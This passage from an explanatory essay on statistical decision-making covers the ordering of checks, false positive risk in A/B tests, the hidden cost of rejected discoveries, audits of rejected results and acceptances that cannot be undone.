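The full test should come first here, even though it takes more resources. The team should divide the resources each check uses by the share of results it rejects, and start with the check that has the lower figure. The quick look scores 10 and the full test 3.3. If the quick look used only 0.1 units, its figure would be 1 and it should go first. This rule assumes that both checks are worth running. A check that rejects many genuine results does harm in either position.

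### Why a second run of the same evaluator adds little

The jump from 55 to 96 per cent depends on the second check being independent of the first. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice artificially doubles its impact on the estimated probability. In the extreme case, an exploit passes the same flawed evaluator every time, so a second pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

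Usually some of the error is random, so a rerun provides a little evidence. Suppose that among results that have passed once, 99 per cent of the genuine ones and 90 per cent of the spurious ones pass again. A second pass then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and raises the probability that the result is genuine from 55 to 57 per cent. If doing the rerun counts as a loss of 1, it is not worth doing, because the team's average loss would be 9.7 with it and 9.0 without it.

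The problem also affects attempts to measure how good a check is. Swets and colleagues describe researchers who evaluate a medical scanner but use its images to help establish which patients are ill, which makes the scanner look more accurate than it is. An engineer who used the same simulator to score designs and to decide which ones are genuine would make the same mistake.

### How often luck explains a successful test

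Running a test again on new data is much more useful when luck is the main suspect. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, calculated how often a statistically significant improvement on a website is only luck, a figure they call the false positive risk. If *b* is now the share of tested ideas that truly help, the risk is

0.025(1 − *b*) / (0.025(1 − *b*) + power × *b*)

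Power is the probability that a test detects a real improvement. The 0.025 is half the usual 5 per cent standard, because half of the lucky extremes look like harm. (The calculation of 89 per cent for Bing used the full 5 per cent, so it gave a higher risk.)

| Source of the estimate | Ideas that help | Risk at 20% power | Risk at 50% power | Risk at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb search | 8% | 59% | 37% | 26% |
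| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% | 53% | 31% | 22% |
| Bing | 15% | 41% | 22% | 15% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a web analyst | 20% | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 20% | 9% | 6% |

At Airbnb search, the risk that a statistically significant improvement is luck is about 25 per cent even in a test of recommended size, not the 5 per cent that many people assume for every test. In a small test, most significant improvements are luck. The success rates used in this calculation are only approximate, because companies count success differently and never learn the true rate. The calculation also leaves out bugs.

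A company can estimate its own base rate from the share of its tests that show a significant improvement. Kohavi gives the method in a comment on the paper. Applied to improvements alone, it is

base rate = (share of tests that win − 0.025) / (power − 0.025)

If 5 per cent of tests win, with 80 per cent power and a 2.5 per cent false positive rate, the base rate of real improvements is about 3 per cent (0.025/0.775), and nearly half the wins are due to luck.

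In another comment, Kohavi describes a rule at Airbnb search that works like Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds. It uses the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect. The team accepted a result if its p-value was below 0.01 and reran the test if it was between 0.01 and 0.10.

Low power is especially misleading when the result looks spectacular. In December 2021, the website GuessTheTest reported that a new page had raised a site's conversion rate by 337 per cent. Twelve of 75 visitors to the new page did what the site wanted, compared with three of 82 on the old page, and the p-value was 0.009. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that a test this small had only a 3 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent improvement. The likelihood ratio of a significant result is therefore 0.03/0.025, or 1.2. Even if one in three ideas helped,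 there would be a 63 per cent chance that this result was luck.

A reader objected that a test of this size could easily detect a 337 per cent improvement, so it made little sense to judge it by its power to detect a 10 per cent one. Kohavi replied that testers must choose the effect size beforehand and that anything above 5 per cent is rare. The objection would be strong in a field where huge improvements were common, so the answer depends on how often real effects are extreme, as it did for Bing's alarm.

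The claim that rounded corners raise clicks by 55 per cent, which failed when Kohavi and colleagues retested it, had the same weakness. Their 2026 paper estimates that the original test had a 3 per cent chance of detecting a 2 per cent gain. A significant result from such a test would exaggerate the gain about 28 times on average, turning 2 per cent into 56. The published figure is therefore about what a lucky test of a small improvement would show.

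The original test, which reported a 55 per cent gain from rounded corners, had fewer than 500 visits to each version. Detecting even a 2 per cent gain reliably would have taken more than 516,000 users for each. Three retests, two lasting sixteen weeks and one lasting six, gave a combined estimate of 0.21 per cent. Even the largest had only a 39 per cent chance of detecting a gain that small, so the retests are convincing evidence that the 55 per cent figure is wrong, but they don't settle whether rounded corners help slightly.

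### When nobody knows what a lost discovery is worth

*R* is usually the hardest number to estimate, because nobody sees what a discarded discovery would have done. Kaivanto and Steel point out that researchers may not foresee a hypothesis's practical uses or its effect on science. The value also depends on what others already know, since one more test of a well-studied hypothesis may matter less than the first.

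A rough estimate of *R* is often enough. With the same 6 per cent base rate, a loss of 20 from a false acceptance and a loss of 1 for each check, rejecting everything is best only if *R* is below about 34, and accepting everything is best only if *R* is above about 5,600. Checking is best for values in between, so people who disagree about whether a discovery is worth 50 or 5,000 can still agree to check it.

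The team is more likely to go wrong by using the value of a typical discovery instead of the average. Suppose that 99 of every 100 genuine results are worth 10 and the other is worth 9,010. The average is 100, but nearly everyone would estimate 10 from experience. If the team used that figure, it would reject every result without checking it and lose the one discovery that accounts for 90 per cent of the value.

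Another approach is to work backwards from the threshold a team already uses. Kaivanto and Steel do this for the 5 per cent standard of statistical significance. For a test that tells real effects from chance fairly well, they find that the standard minimizes average losses only if

((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*A* / *R*) = 3.63

This standard implies that a false acceptance is about a quarter as bad as a false rejection when the base rate is 6 per cent, and 3.6 times as bad when it is 50 per cent. A field that uses the same standard for unlikely and likely hypotheses therefore weighs the two mistakes very differently in each case, probably without intending to. Kaivanto and Steel stress that these values would justify the standard but may not be why anyone adopted it.

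### Finding out what was in the reject pile

A team can usually learn how an accepted result turned out, but a rejected one has no outcome to record. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in medicine, where Swets and colleagues note that pathologists mostly examine tissue from patients whose tests suggested disease, and that confirming someone was healthy may take years of follow-up.

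A good check can produce the same records as one that rejects half of all discoveries. The table shows both checks applied to 1,000 surprising results.

| | Good check | Poor check |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine results among the 1,000 | 60 | 114 |
| Genuine results accepted | 57 | 57 |
| Spurious results accepted | 47 | 47 |
| Results rejected | 896 | 896 |
| Genuine results among those rejected | 3 | 57 |
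| Loss from false rejections | 300 | 5,700 |

Both teams accept 104 results and later learn that 57 were genuine. The second team cannot tell from these figures that it rejected as many genuine discoveries as it accepted.

The direct remedy is to audit a random sample of the rejected results. If each team examines 50, the team with the poor check will find about three discoveries on average and has a 3 per cent chance of finding none. The team with the good check has an 84 per cent chance of finding none. The sample must be random, because reviewers who pick the most promising rejects will learn little about the rest. The audit also needs a better check than the one that rejected the results, or it will mostly repeat the same decisions.

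An audit of rejected results can reveal a large problem more easily than it can rule out a small one. If a team checks 50 rejects and finds nothing genuine, 6 per cent of the pile could still plausibly be genuine. To show with similar confidence that the share is below 0.3 per cent, the team would have to check nearly two-thirds of the pile. Some rejected results can't be examined afterwards, such as the balloon routes that Loon's staff overrode. To audit results like these, the team has to choose a few at random beforehand and let them run despite its doubts.

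Planting solutions that are odd but known to be sound gives quicker feedback than waiting for rare discoveries. A manager could add Hodjat's short multiplexer program or Krenn's two-crystal design to the candidates and see whether the reviewers reject it. This measures how many genuine results the check passes, and planting exploits in the same way can measure how many spurious results get through.

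Small numbers limit this method too. If reviewers accept all 20 planted solutions, they could still be rejecting up to 14 per cent of such results. Reviewers may also recognize a famous example, and a solution already known to be sound is probably easier to judge than one nobody has understood. Swets and colleagues describe a similar bias in medical studies that include only patients whose disease a pathologist has confirmed, since those patients tend to be easier to diagnose.

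### Acceptances that can't be undone

A limited trial reduces *A* instead of improving the estimate of *p*. Suppose the team can try a result on a small scale, so that a spurious one loses 2 instead of 20. The threshold for starting a trial is then 2/102, or about 2 per cent. With a base rate of 6 per cent, the average loss from trying every result is 0.94 × 2, or 1.88, compared with 2.24 from checking them. This assumes that the trial reveals which results are genuine and that the delay causes no loss.

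Trials often don't meet those assumptions. Bing's faulty search results raised revenue during a short test, and the harm would have appeared only later, as people stopped using Bing. Some decisions also can't be tested in a small trial. A laboratory can't build 2 per cent of a gravitational-wave detector to see whether the layout works, and a company that publishes code can't recall every copy.

Published claims are also hard to withdraw. In 2010, a study of 42 students reported that holding an expansive "power pose" for a minute changed people's hormone levels and made them feel more powerful. A larger study failed to reproduce the result in 2015, and a year later the original study's lead author wrote that she did not believe the effects were real. Kohavi and colleagues estimate that people still played a talk promoting the idea 2.1 million times in the year starting in October 2024.

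If an acceptance is permanent, *A* must include all the later harm that nobody can stop. The formula also uses only averages, so it is a poor guide when one mistake could bankrupt the company or kill people. A team can't make up for such a loss with gains from its other decisions, and may reasonably require more certainty than the formula implies.

A rejection is easier to reverse if the team keeps the candidate, its score and the conditions of the test. *R* then shrinks to the loss from finding the discovery later, provided somebody goes back to it. If the loss would be 10 from the delay and 200 from a permanent false acceptance, the threshold is 200/210, or 95 per cent. Auditors can also sample the archived rejections.
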